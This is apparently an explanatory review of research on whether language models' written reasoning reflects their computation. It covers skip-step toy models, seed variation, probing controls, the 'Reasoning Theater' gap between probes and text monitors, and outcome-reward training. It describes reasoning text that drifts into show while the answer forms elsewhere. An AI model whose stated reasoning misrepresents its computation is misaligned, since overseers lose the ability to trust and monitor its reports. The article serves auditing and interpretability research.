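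The researchers put errors into some training examples. With probability ε₁, they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the question with a random number. With probability ε₂, they replaced the first number in the written step. They left the answer unchanged, so an example with an error in the step might be 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96.

Given that question and step, a stepwise model uses the step and answers 21, while a skip-step model uses the question and answers 96. A model is perfectly stepwise or perfectly skip-step only if it behaves this way on every combination of question and step, including mismatched ones.

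One kind of measure checks whether the model's own text is consistent. The models learn to imitate the errors in their training data, so some of the steps they write are wrong. The reasoning inconsistency ratio is the share of those cases in which the answer is right anyway:

RIR₁ = (wrong step and right answer) / (wrong step)

If a model writes a wrong step in each of 100 problems and still gets 80 of the answers right, its RIR₁ is 80%. A stepwise model scores 0%, because subtracting correctly from a wrong number never gives the right answer on this task.

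For the other kind of measure, the researchers replaced the first number in the model's written step with a random one and recorded how often the model's most likely answer stayed the same. This interventional non-flip rate (INR) is 100% for a skip-step model and about 1% for a stepwise model, because the random number occasionally matches the original. Interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) measures how much the replacement shifts the probabilities of all possible answers.

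For each level of noise in the question, RIR₁ and INR stayed close to zero while the noise in the step was low, then rose steeply once that noise passed a threshold. Models trained on error-free data were also stepwise, although skipping the step would have predicted that data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since computing the answer from the written step takes one operation and computing it from the question takes two.

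One experiment tested the idea with harder questions of the form (a + b) × c − d. The step had to be noisier before the models began to skip it. This experiment also used a smaller modulus, 29. The paper doesn't say whether the models with easier questions used it too, so the modulus may explain part of the difference.

A second test put the easier expression first, as in 18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96, with no errors in the data. The models still answered from the easier expression, which was now the question, and RIR₁ went from 0 to 1. The accompanying text calls this a drop, but the table and the explanation imply a rise. A model may therefore ignore a written step that is more complicated than the question, even if its training data contains no errors.

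### Why a falling loss leads away from the step

With ε₁ at 0.01 and ε₂ at 0.1, the models went through four phases. First, they learned the format of the sums within about 1,000 updates. They then reasoned stepwise, with about 90% accuracy. In the third, mixed phase, accuracy stayed near 90%, and the models answered confidently when the question and the step agreed but spread their probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the two disagreed. Finally, they switched to skip-step reasoning and reached about 99% accuracy.

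The model switches because the question predicts the answer correctly in 99% of the training examples, while the step does so in 90%. A stepwise model that puts 90% confidence in the step and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 0.78 on the answer. Nearly nine-tenths of that loss comes from the 10% of examples with an error in the step, and in almost all of those the question gives the right answer. The model can reduce its loss much further only by using the question.

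The same calculation works for the other noise levels the researchers tracked during training. It assumes that the model's confidence matches the reliability of whatever it uses.

| How the model answers | ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the written step | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| From both if they agree, otherwise at random | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
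| From the question | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| From the best weighting of both | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Phase at the end of training | Skip-step | Mixed | Stepwise |

In the first column, the loss falls with each phase. In the last, the model starts with the better source, and switching would not lower the loss. The middle column is harder to explain, because guessing at random when the sources conflict is worse than relying on either one. Wang and colleagues suggest that training got stuck there. The model may instead have divided its probability mainly between the two conflicting answers. That would lower the loss considerably, but their method might still label the checkpoint mixed, because it chooses the nearest of three reference patterns.

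In the first and last columns, training approached the best weighting of both sources. The final model in the first column is therefore not quite a pure skip-step model. The best weighting assigns the question's answer a probability of about 91% when the step conflicts with the question, and nearly 100% when they agree. INR does not detect this difference because the most likely answer stays the same, so an auditor should also record the probabilities.

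During the mixed phase, the models' average uncertainty (prediction entropy) rose for a while even though the training loss kept falling. The researchers interpret this as a form of self-verification, in which the network compares the two results and its predictions become less certain when the results conflict. In support, they found that the difference in the network's activations between consistent and inconsistent sums peaked at around the same time.

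But their account doesn't fully explain the rise. Only about 11% of the sums contain a conflict, and the model becomes more certain about the rest. If the stepwise model's confidence matched its accuracy, average entropy should have fallen from 0.78 to 0.50. The stepwise model may have been overconfident, or the later uncertainty may have extended to sums without a conflict. Measuring entropy separately on sums with and without a conflict would help settle this.

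The paper is also inconsistent about which noise favors skipping. In the main text, the researchers write that more noise in the prompt pushes models towards skip-step reasoning. But the plots they cite hold prompt noise at 0.1 and vary the noise in the step, and in the appendix they associate more prompt noise with stepwise reasoning. The appendix must be right, since errors in the question make it a less reliable guide to the answer.

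Real training data can contain the harmful kind of noise, because if developers keep every worked solution that ends in the right answer, they will keep some with faulty steps. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged fine-tuning may reduce faithfulness. In their experiments, it did so when the steps were less reliable than the questions. Otherwise, long training did not lead to skipping.

The phases also varied with the random seed used to generate the training set. Across three sets generated in the same way but with different seeds, the phases began at different times, and some models ended in different phases. A five-layer model passed through the early phases much faster. Its INR fell sharply and returned to 100% between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, so an auditor with one checkpoint every 10,000 updates could have missed the stepwise phase.

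### The shortcut experiment

The paper's evidence that shortcuts encourage skipping is weaker than it seems. The sums in this experiment had the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38. The researchers treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut, reasoning that the answer is then often 0.

They write that INR was lower on the shortcut sums, "indicating a stronger reliance on skip-step reasoning". By their own definition, a lower INR indicates the opposite. The figure's caption describes INR as becoming large early, and the higher RIR₁ and lower IDS also point towards more skipping, so "lower" is probably a slip for "higher".

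Even a higher INR would not show that the models used the shortcut, because a perfectly stepwise model also keeps its answer with probability gcd(c, 38)/38 when d is replaced at random, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the written step contains, so replacing d cannot change it. When c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so a random replacement leaves it unchanged half the time.

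| Sums tested | INR of a perfectly stepwise model |
|---|---|
| c = 0 | 100% |
| c = 19 | 50% |
| c = 2 | 5% |
| All three shortcuts, in equal numbers | 52% |
| Full test set | 8% |

A model that never skipped a step would therefore score far higher on the shortcut sums. RIR₁ has the same problem, with baselines of about 50% against 5%. The case c = 2 is hardly a shortcut, since the answer is 0 only about 5% of the time. To measure skipping, a researcher would have to subtract these baselines or test only sums in which changing a step must change the answer.

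### Do equally accurate runs work differently?

Underspecification can appear in a model's behavior, as it did with McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT. Interpretability researchers have also looked for it inside networks.

For a while, the standard example was the "clock" and "pizza" networks of *The Clock and the Pizza*, which place each number on a circle, like the hours on a dial. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. Opposite numbers have their midpoint at the center, where the slices meet, so a network using the pizza algorithm needs several circles with the numbers in different orders. Among runs with 100% validation accuracy, some appeared to use the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. In one pizza-like network, the score for the right answer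 depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, as expected from the pizza algorithm, while in a clock-like network it mostly did not depend on that distance.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reanalyzed two of the original trained networks, one of each kind. They studied related neurons in the first layer as a group and found the same flat disc in both networks, the pattern of the pizza algorithm. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. This goes further than *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, in which many of the same researchers had accepted clocks and pizzas as different low-level versions of one algorithm. A shared first-layer pattern doesn't by itself explain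 why the outputs differed, but modular addition is no longer a clear case of two mechanisms. The original runs also weren't a clean test of seeds, because they also varied in attention strength and sometimes in width.

More recently, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They took the outputs of chosen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) from one prompt and inserted them while the model processed another prompt with a different answer. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer more than 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another needed five. The two runs were 99% and 97% accurate on the task.

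A count like this depends on the cutoff. In a smaller recurrent network, the count dropped from four units to three between two checkpoints because the best set of three had just passed the 90% cutoff, though the network's accuracy was at or close to 100% at both checkpoints. A count also shows how widely a network spreads its answer, not which rule it follows, so the same explanation in words could be faithful for both language model runs.

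*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same broad internal organization in four training runs with different seeds, though the researchers studied only one run closely. The runs differed most clearly in how one part of that organization developed. This is a reason to expect the path of training to vary more between seeds than the large-scale result does.

Training runs can become less alike even as their loss falls. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between roughly 256 and 2,000 updates, the runs' predictions grew further apart while every run's loss was falling. The larger models' predictions later converged again, but the smallest models' never did. On rare words, the runs ended up further apart than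 they were before training. These are differences in output, so they don't show which mechanisms the models used.

An explanation that stays the same across checkpoints or seeds may seem more trustworthy. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, score this stability as

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average change in the importance scores that an explanation gives to the input features. They suggest using the score to choose checkpoints. But an explanation that never changes scores a perfect 1, even if the mechanism changes completely. The models trained on sums produced the same kind of written step before and after they began to ignore it. Sengupta and colleagues do say that their score is no replacement for a test of faithfulness.

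### Checkpoints of real language models

Few auditors can afford to pretrain a large model several times, but some developers publish their checkpoints. Mayne and colleagues used checkpoints from Olmo 3, an open family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to track normalized simulatability gain (NSG) during training.

NSG was flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the final base model. It then rose through post-training (fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning). The 32B reasoning model reached its highest NSG, 34.3%, at the last checkpoint.

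All the models first learned from demonstrations that included written reasoning. The only interruption in the rise came when some of them then trained on a second set of demonstrations, meant for assistants that answer without extended reasoning. Their NSG dropped below that of the checkpoint they had started from.

Part of the overall rise could come from more consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, even a perfect explanation can't make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this limits NSG to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, two other models. Suppose a model's explanations always achieve half of the possible gain. If post-training raises the ceiling from 60% to 80%, NSG will rise from 30% to 40% although the explanations are no better. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs a ceiling for each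 checkpoint, and several seeds to tell how much of the change would recur. Mayne and colleagues say only that post-training may improve faithfulness, and that other model families might behave differently.

The drop at the second fine-tuning stage fits other evidence that fine-tuning data affects faithfulness. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned language models on chess and then applied reinforcement learning. Models first trained to output the best move directly later wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with the move they chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning was consistent with their moves. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), fine-tuning on reasoning text made the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B more faithful.

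Faithfulness can also fall in the later stages of training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that it often fell during reinforcement learning in models that process both images and text. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 result because the studies used different measures, and a single model could get worse on one while improving on the other. In the image-and-text study, another language model judged the written reasoning, while NSG measures whether an explanation helps to predict answers to related questions.

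The length of the reasoning can change too. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming, maths and common-sense questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. At first the reasoning grew longer but accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy then rose, the length peaked, and the reasoning became shorter while accuracy held steady. By the end, the models did about as well without reasoning as with it. When a model's reasoning started to shorten, its performance on tasks it wasn't being trained on began to fall.

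This resembles the move from stepwise to skip-step reasoning, but a model that can answer without reasoning may still use the reasoning when it writes some. Only changing the text would reveal whether it does. Singh and colleagues also found that correct reasoning became less common as answers improved. However, they counted reasoning as correct only if it left out no steps, so the decline could come from shorter reasoning that was no less truthful.

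The evidence for the four stages is thin. The paper gives few figures, and the models listed in its description of the experiment differ from those in its results. The researchers trained for 100 iterations and say that for one analysis they examined the model every 50 iterations. If both numbers count the same kind of iteration, that analysis had at most three checkpoints per run, which is too few to locate four stages.

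### Planning a comparison

An auditor who can choose which checkpoints to save and how many runs to make could proceed as follows.

1. **Save checkpoints closely at first, then further apart.** Fehlauer and colleagues used updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. That makes 19 checkpoints per run, or 95 for five seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) instead tested nine seeds of a very small model at all 154 available checkpoints, or 1,386 copies in total. Doubling leaves wide gaps late in training, so the auditor should also save a copy before and after each post-training stage, and several within it. Sudden drops in loss deserve extra checkpoints, since most of them coincided with a change of phase in the models trained on sums.

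2. **Use the same test questions throughout.** Some should have a written step that conflicts with the question, chosen so that the two lead to different answers. For each checkpoint, the auditor records how many answers follow the step, how many follow the question and how many follow neither. If these shares go from 80%, 15% and 5% to 20%, 75% and 5%, the model has largely stopped using the step. A rise in the third share might indicate a mixed phase. The probabilities of both answers should be part of the record.

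3. **Run a few other tests on each checkpoint.** Accuracy with and without written reasoning shows whether the model still needs the text. From fine-tuning onwards, when the model can follow instructions, the auditor can add a hint test and NSG. Asking each question several times gives the ceiling on NSG and shows how often answers change by chance.

4. **Set aside failed runs before looking at their explanations.** In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight seeds trained badly. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.6 or more, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. The researchers excluded them on that basis alone, and warn that broken models can look deceptively easy to interpret. An auditor who excluded runs after seeing the faithfulness results could easily discard the inconvenient ones.

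5. **Choose the number of seeds by how rare a difference should be detectable.** If a share p of all runs would end with a different mechanism, the chance that n runs include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 20%, three seeds give a 49% chance, five give 67% and ten give 89%. Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence. If five runs all end the same way, up to 45% of further runs could still differ, at 95% confidence. With ten runs, the figure is 26%. Five seeds are a reasonable minimum for finding common differences, and ten are better if the auditor wants to claim that a result is typical. For a large model, the affordable option is to repeat only the fine-tuning from one pretrained checkpoint, which leaves out any variation that arises in pretraining.

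6. **Check an apparent change on new questions.** With 100 questions, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000, it is about 3. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims close to the cutoff 38% of the time. The auditor should also follow each seed separately. If five runs switch to skip-step reasoning at different times, their average will show a gradual decline that did not happen in any of them.

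## Using probes to compare what a model holds with what it says

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with its text. They can show that a checkpoint has stopped using its written step, but not what the network computes instead. To look inside the network, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one piece of information from the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

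Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a waterbird classifier registers the background. The auditor runs a few thousand photographs through the finished network, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each photograph "water" or "land". The probe learns weights w and a constant b so that

P(water) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

fits the labels, while the network itself stays as it was. The photographs should be evenly split between matching and mismatched backgrounds, so that the probe can't score well by reading the bird.

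The probe's success on new photographs doesn't show that the network uses the background, or that an explanation highlighting only the bird is false, because later layers may not use the information the probe reads. Finding the bird's shape in the activations doesn't confirm an explanation that cites the shape either, since the shape may not have affected the answer.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself from any activations that identify the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy might come from this. Their probes read a word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can learn these tags only by memorising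 each word's tag.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large one is also very good at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

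*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags are absent from the activations. Activations encode each word's identity, which may be enough to recover the tags. The paper found that a method that should have had little capacity of its own still reached 74% on random tags, so low selectivity may come from the activations as well as from the probe.

Probes on written reasoning need a different control, because a probe may do well just by recognising how far along the text is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls. One gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among activations at that position. None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

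### Why unused information stays in the network

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense in other sentences. With one architecture, the probe identified the tense correctly 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probing a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs gave 82.9%.

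Much of this information came from word vectors already trained on a large body of text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for that architecture on the full dataset. This was still above chance, and accuracy again hardly depended on whether tense could help with the task. In an artificial task, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. A probe could detect whether a string contained a "c", although the researchers had inserted that letter at random and it had no bearing on the answer.

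Later training has no particular tendency to erase what pretraining put there. Divide the activations into a part u that affects the output and a part v that doesn't. If L is the loss, then

∂L/∂v = 0

so gradient descent gets no signal to change v. Updates that improve other features may disturb it by accident. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, but the effect is usually slight. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 updates shrink a weight by about 1%, and a probe can make up for a weaker signal by using larger weights.

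Networks seem to keep less irrelevant information when they have less room for it. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks with smaller internal representations did the task equally well but held less information about the irrelevant letter. Large language models have much more room, so an auditor should expect to find plenty of information in them that doesn't influence the answer being examined.

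### Removing a feature to see whether behavior changes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe and deleted the direction it used,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and continued until no probe did better than guessing the commonest label. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

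| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read the properties in both the second and last rows, but only deleting part of speech did much harm. The first row is nearly useless, because BERT's layer has just 768 dimensions and deleting almost any 738 of them would ruin it.

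Even the last row needs careful interpretation, because BERT could see the word it was predicting in this experiment, whereas in training the word is hidden. With the word hidden, deleting the phrase-start directions lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Earlier layers may also have used phrase boundaries before the point of deletion.

Later work found more serious problems. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. If profession and gender are correlated, a probe for gender can put some weight on features of profession, even when the gender features alone would let the probe predict gender with 100% accuracy. The researchers prove this for linear probes that maximise the margin between classes,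 provided the profession features also separate the genders among the hardest examples. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the profession features, and the resulting errors look like evidence that the classifier used gender.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the BERT experiments with two other removal methods. Both passed the information controls that the original method failed.

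Deletion can also remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects to the common shortcut of deleting only one direction. Suppose the activations contain the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The model then fails if later layers use the first copy and performs as before if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

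In Jiang's small networks, deleting one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy on a nested-brackets task by nearly a third, although a new probe was still 100% accurate. On two other tasks, including whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting up to 100 directions removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

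Jiang concludes that the networks relied on information that had looked unused. However, the probes were reading the answer to the task itself, mostly in the last layer, and deleting the answer just before the output is almost bound to cause errors. The more useful lesson is to train a new probe after every deletion to check that the deletion worked, though this check covers only information that a linear probe can read.

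### Reasoning Theater

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to ask whether reasoning models settle on an answer before their text reveals it. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

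- An attention probe combined the activations of all the tokens so far and gave a probability for each option. The researchers trained it on MMLU-Redux and applied it to GPQA-Diamond unchanged.
- Forced answering, a form of truncation test, made the model choose an option at that point.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial text and named the option that the model was heading for, or gave no prediction if the text didn't show one.

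On the easy questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor was. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all the points where the reasoning was cut off. On the hard questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, and the probe averaged 67.8%.

The researchers summarise the difference as a performativity rate, the gap between the average slopes of two accuracy curves over the length of the reasoning. A high rate means that the monitor's accuracy improved much more with additional text than the accuracy of the probe or forced answering did.

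| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS's rate fell only by about half. A rate near zero doesn't rule out a gap. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 10% to 50%, the rate would be 0 even though the probe was 40 points ahead throughout. Part of the gap also comes from the instructions, because the monitor was told to give no prediction rather than guess too early, whereas the probe always favors some option.

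As a control, the researchers trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, whose random tags recur in the test data. A probe trained on random labels can't predict the answers to new questions, however much it memorises, so it would score near chance anyway. The agreement with forced answering is better evidence that the probe detects something real.

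The text was partly informative. On 215 of 522 easy questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident at every point. Those chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or corrections per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The results were inconsistent on whether such moments occurred close to shifts in the probe's confidence.

Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it, on the easy questions only. Average probe accuracy rose with size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion, against 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the small models, especially in the first half of the reasoning, but it closed faster in DeepSeek-R1. They take this to mean that smaller models need more of their written reasoning for the same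 question. However, the smaller models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in training as well as size, and the probes failed to train on many layers of the 14 and 32 billion parameter models.

### Is the later reasoning for show?

An answer that a probe can read early need not be the source of the final answer. Imagine a model that forms a quick guess, ignores it, and works out its answer in the text. On easy questions with four options, suppose the guess is right 90% of the time and the written derivation 95%, with independent errors. The two agree in

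0.90 × 0.95 + (0.10 × 0.05)/3 ≈ 86%

of cases, so a probe that reads the guess will predict the final answer 86% of the time. On hard questions, with a guess that is right 40% of the time and a derivation that is right 75%, the figure is 35%. A model whose answer comes entirely from its text can therefore produce the same contrast between easy and hard questions. It can produce the size trend as well, if larger models make better guesses.

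An example from Boppana and colleagues shows that a probe's early confidence isn't always final. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. Once the generated text included the fact that the question specified Python 3, both the probe's prediction and the answer changed.

Forced answering shows that the model could have stopped early, but not what it uses when it has the remaining text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on easy questions and kept 97% of its accuracy, so the remaining text still helped in a few cases. When Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) altered half the numbers that came after the answer seemed settled, 28% of answers changed.

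*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It reports results from probing five instruction-tuned models just before they began reasoning. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the probes almost perfectly separated future "yes" and "no" answers, with AUROCs of 0.988 or more. The models usually didn't need the reasoning text to reach their answers, since replacing it with dots changed at most 14% of them. But the text could still influence the models, and replacing it with a misleading argument changed between 52% and 78% of answers.

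A probe may also detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a model just before it named a wrong candidate in a puzzle. The probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. This probably doesn't explain Boppana and colleagues' result. When Han and colleagues used a similar attention probe on general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming option, even before the text had mentioned any option.

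Changing the activations is a more direct test. Cox and colleagues pushed them along the probe's direction, which flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so they may only have biased the last word. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe worked well on anachronisms, but pushing had almost no effect. Either that model relied more on the text it wrote or the method didn't suit it.

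To establish that later reasoning doesn't affect the answer, a researcher would have to change the early activations and the text separately. The edit should push the activations towards another option, such as C, and stop before the reasoning starts. The model then writes new reasoning, and the researcher combines the original and edited activations with the original and new texts in turn. The table gives invented probabilities of answering C for each combination.

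| Early activations | Reasoning text | If the text is for show | If the answer comes from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5% | 5% |
| Edited | Original | 80% | 5% |
| Original | Written after the edit | 5% | 80% |
| Edited | Written after the edit | 80% | 80% |

The third row matters most. If the text written after the edit changes the answer by itself, then the text contributes to the answer, even if an early guess shaped every sentence of it. If the answer changes only when both the activations and the text change, either one may be enough to preserve the original answer. Boppana and colleagues didn't edit activations, so their results are much better evidence that the answer is available early than that the reasoning is theatre.

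### Pairing each probe with a control and an intervention

The right control and intervention depend on what the auditor wants to read.

| Information | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The background of a bird photograph | Photographs with bird and background matched half the time | Delete the background's directions and count changed answers |
| The result of a written step | Random results assigned to each position in the text | Insert activations from a sum with a different result |
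| The final answer, before or during reasoning | The option that the text mentions next | Change the early activations and the text separately |

1. Use the model's own answers as labels when probing for its answer, and include questions it got wrong. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just reading the truth.
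2. Start with a small probe, keep all the activations from one question on the same side of the split between training and test data, and report the control score next to the real one.
3. If the probe finds nothing, add a known signal to the activations and check that the probe can detect it. Han and colleagues' probe detected an added answer at a tenth of full strength in one task but missed it in another. A failure to find information means little without this check.
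4. Intervene at the same layer and position that the probe reads. After a deletion, train a new probe to confirm that the information has gone, and compare the damage with that from an equal number of random directions. After an insertion, compare it with activations from an unrelated position.
5. Measure the output that the claim is about. When Han and colleagues swapped the activations that preceded two candidates' names, the next name changed as intended in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap.
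6. Compare the result with the explanation. If deleting the background changes 30% of a classifier's answers and random deletion changes 2%, an explanation that mentions only the bird has left out something that mattered. If both figures are 2%, the probe has given no reason to doubt the explanation, however accurately it reads the background.
7. Train new probes for each checkpoint, since encodings can change during training.

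## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

Probes could often decode the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS early in their reasoning. Both models learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In GRPO, a common version of this method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

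### What the reward selects

Let π(z | x) be the probability that the model writes the chain z for the question x, and let q(z) be the probability that it then answers correctly. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(z | x) · q(z)

Each time the model writes z, training raises or lowers that chain's probability in proportion, on average, to q(z) − J.

Suppose a model writes careful working half the time and a vague plan the other half. The working leads to the right answer in 80% of attempts, and the plan in 40%. The average reward J is then 0.6, so training favors the working (+0.2) over the plan (−0.2). But if the model happened to produce a garbled shorthand that led to the right answer 85% of the time, training would favor that over both. If the model instead took its answer straight from the question and was right 60% of the time whatever it wrote, training would not favor any text over another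 on average, and the text could change at random without affecting the reward.

The first case is a reason to expect more faithful text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this training in effect searches for the chains that most help the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain reasoning the model actually uses. The other two cases are reasons to expect the text to drift from the computation, because training also changes q(z) itself. The model can raise q(z) by learning a direct route from the question to the answer, which makes the text less important.

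A reward for the answer alone also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning steps are true. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small reasoning models, mainly on questions about a supplied text. Training with GRPO and an outcome reward made hallucinated steps worse in chains that ended in correct answers. The paper calls this a loss of faithfulness, meaning faithfulness to the supplied text rather than to the model's computation.

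### Tasks that a model learns without its reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically marked puzzles. They measured two things before and after training.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a graded truncation test. The researchers cut a chain of T tokens after each token k and made the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T is the probability after the full chain,

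CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the chain, CIR is 0. If that probability is 10% for half the chain and 90% for the rest, CIR is about 0.18, using natural logarithms.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning text is enough to reach an answer without the question. The researchers deleted the stated answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

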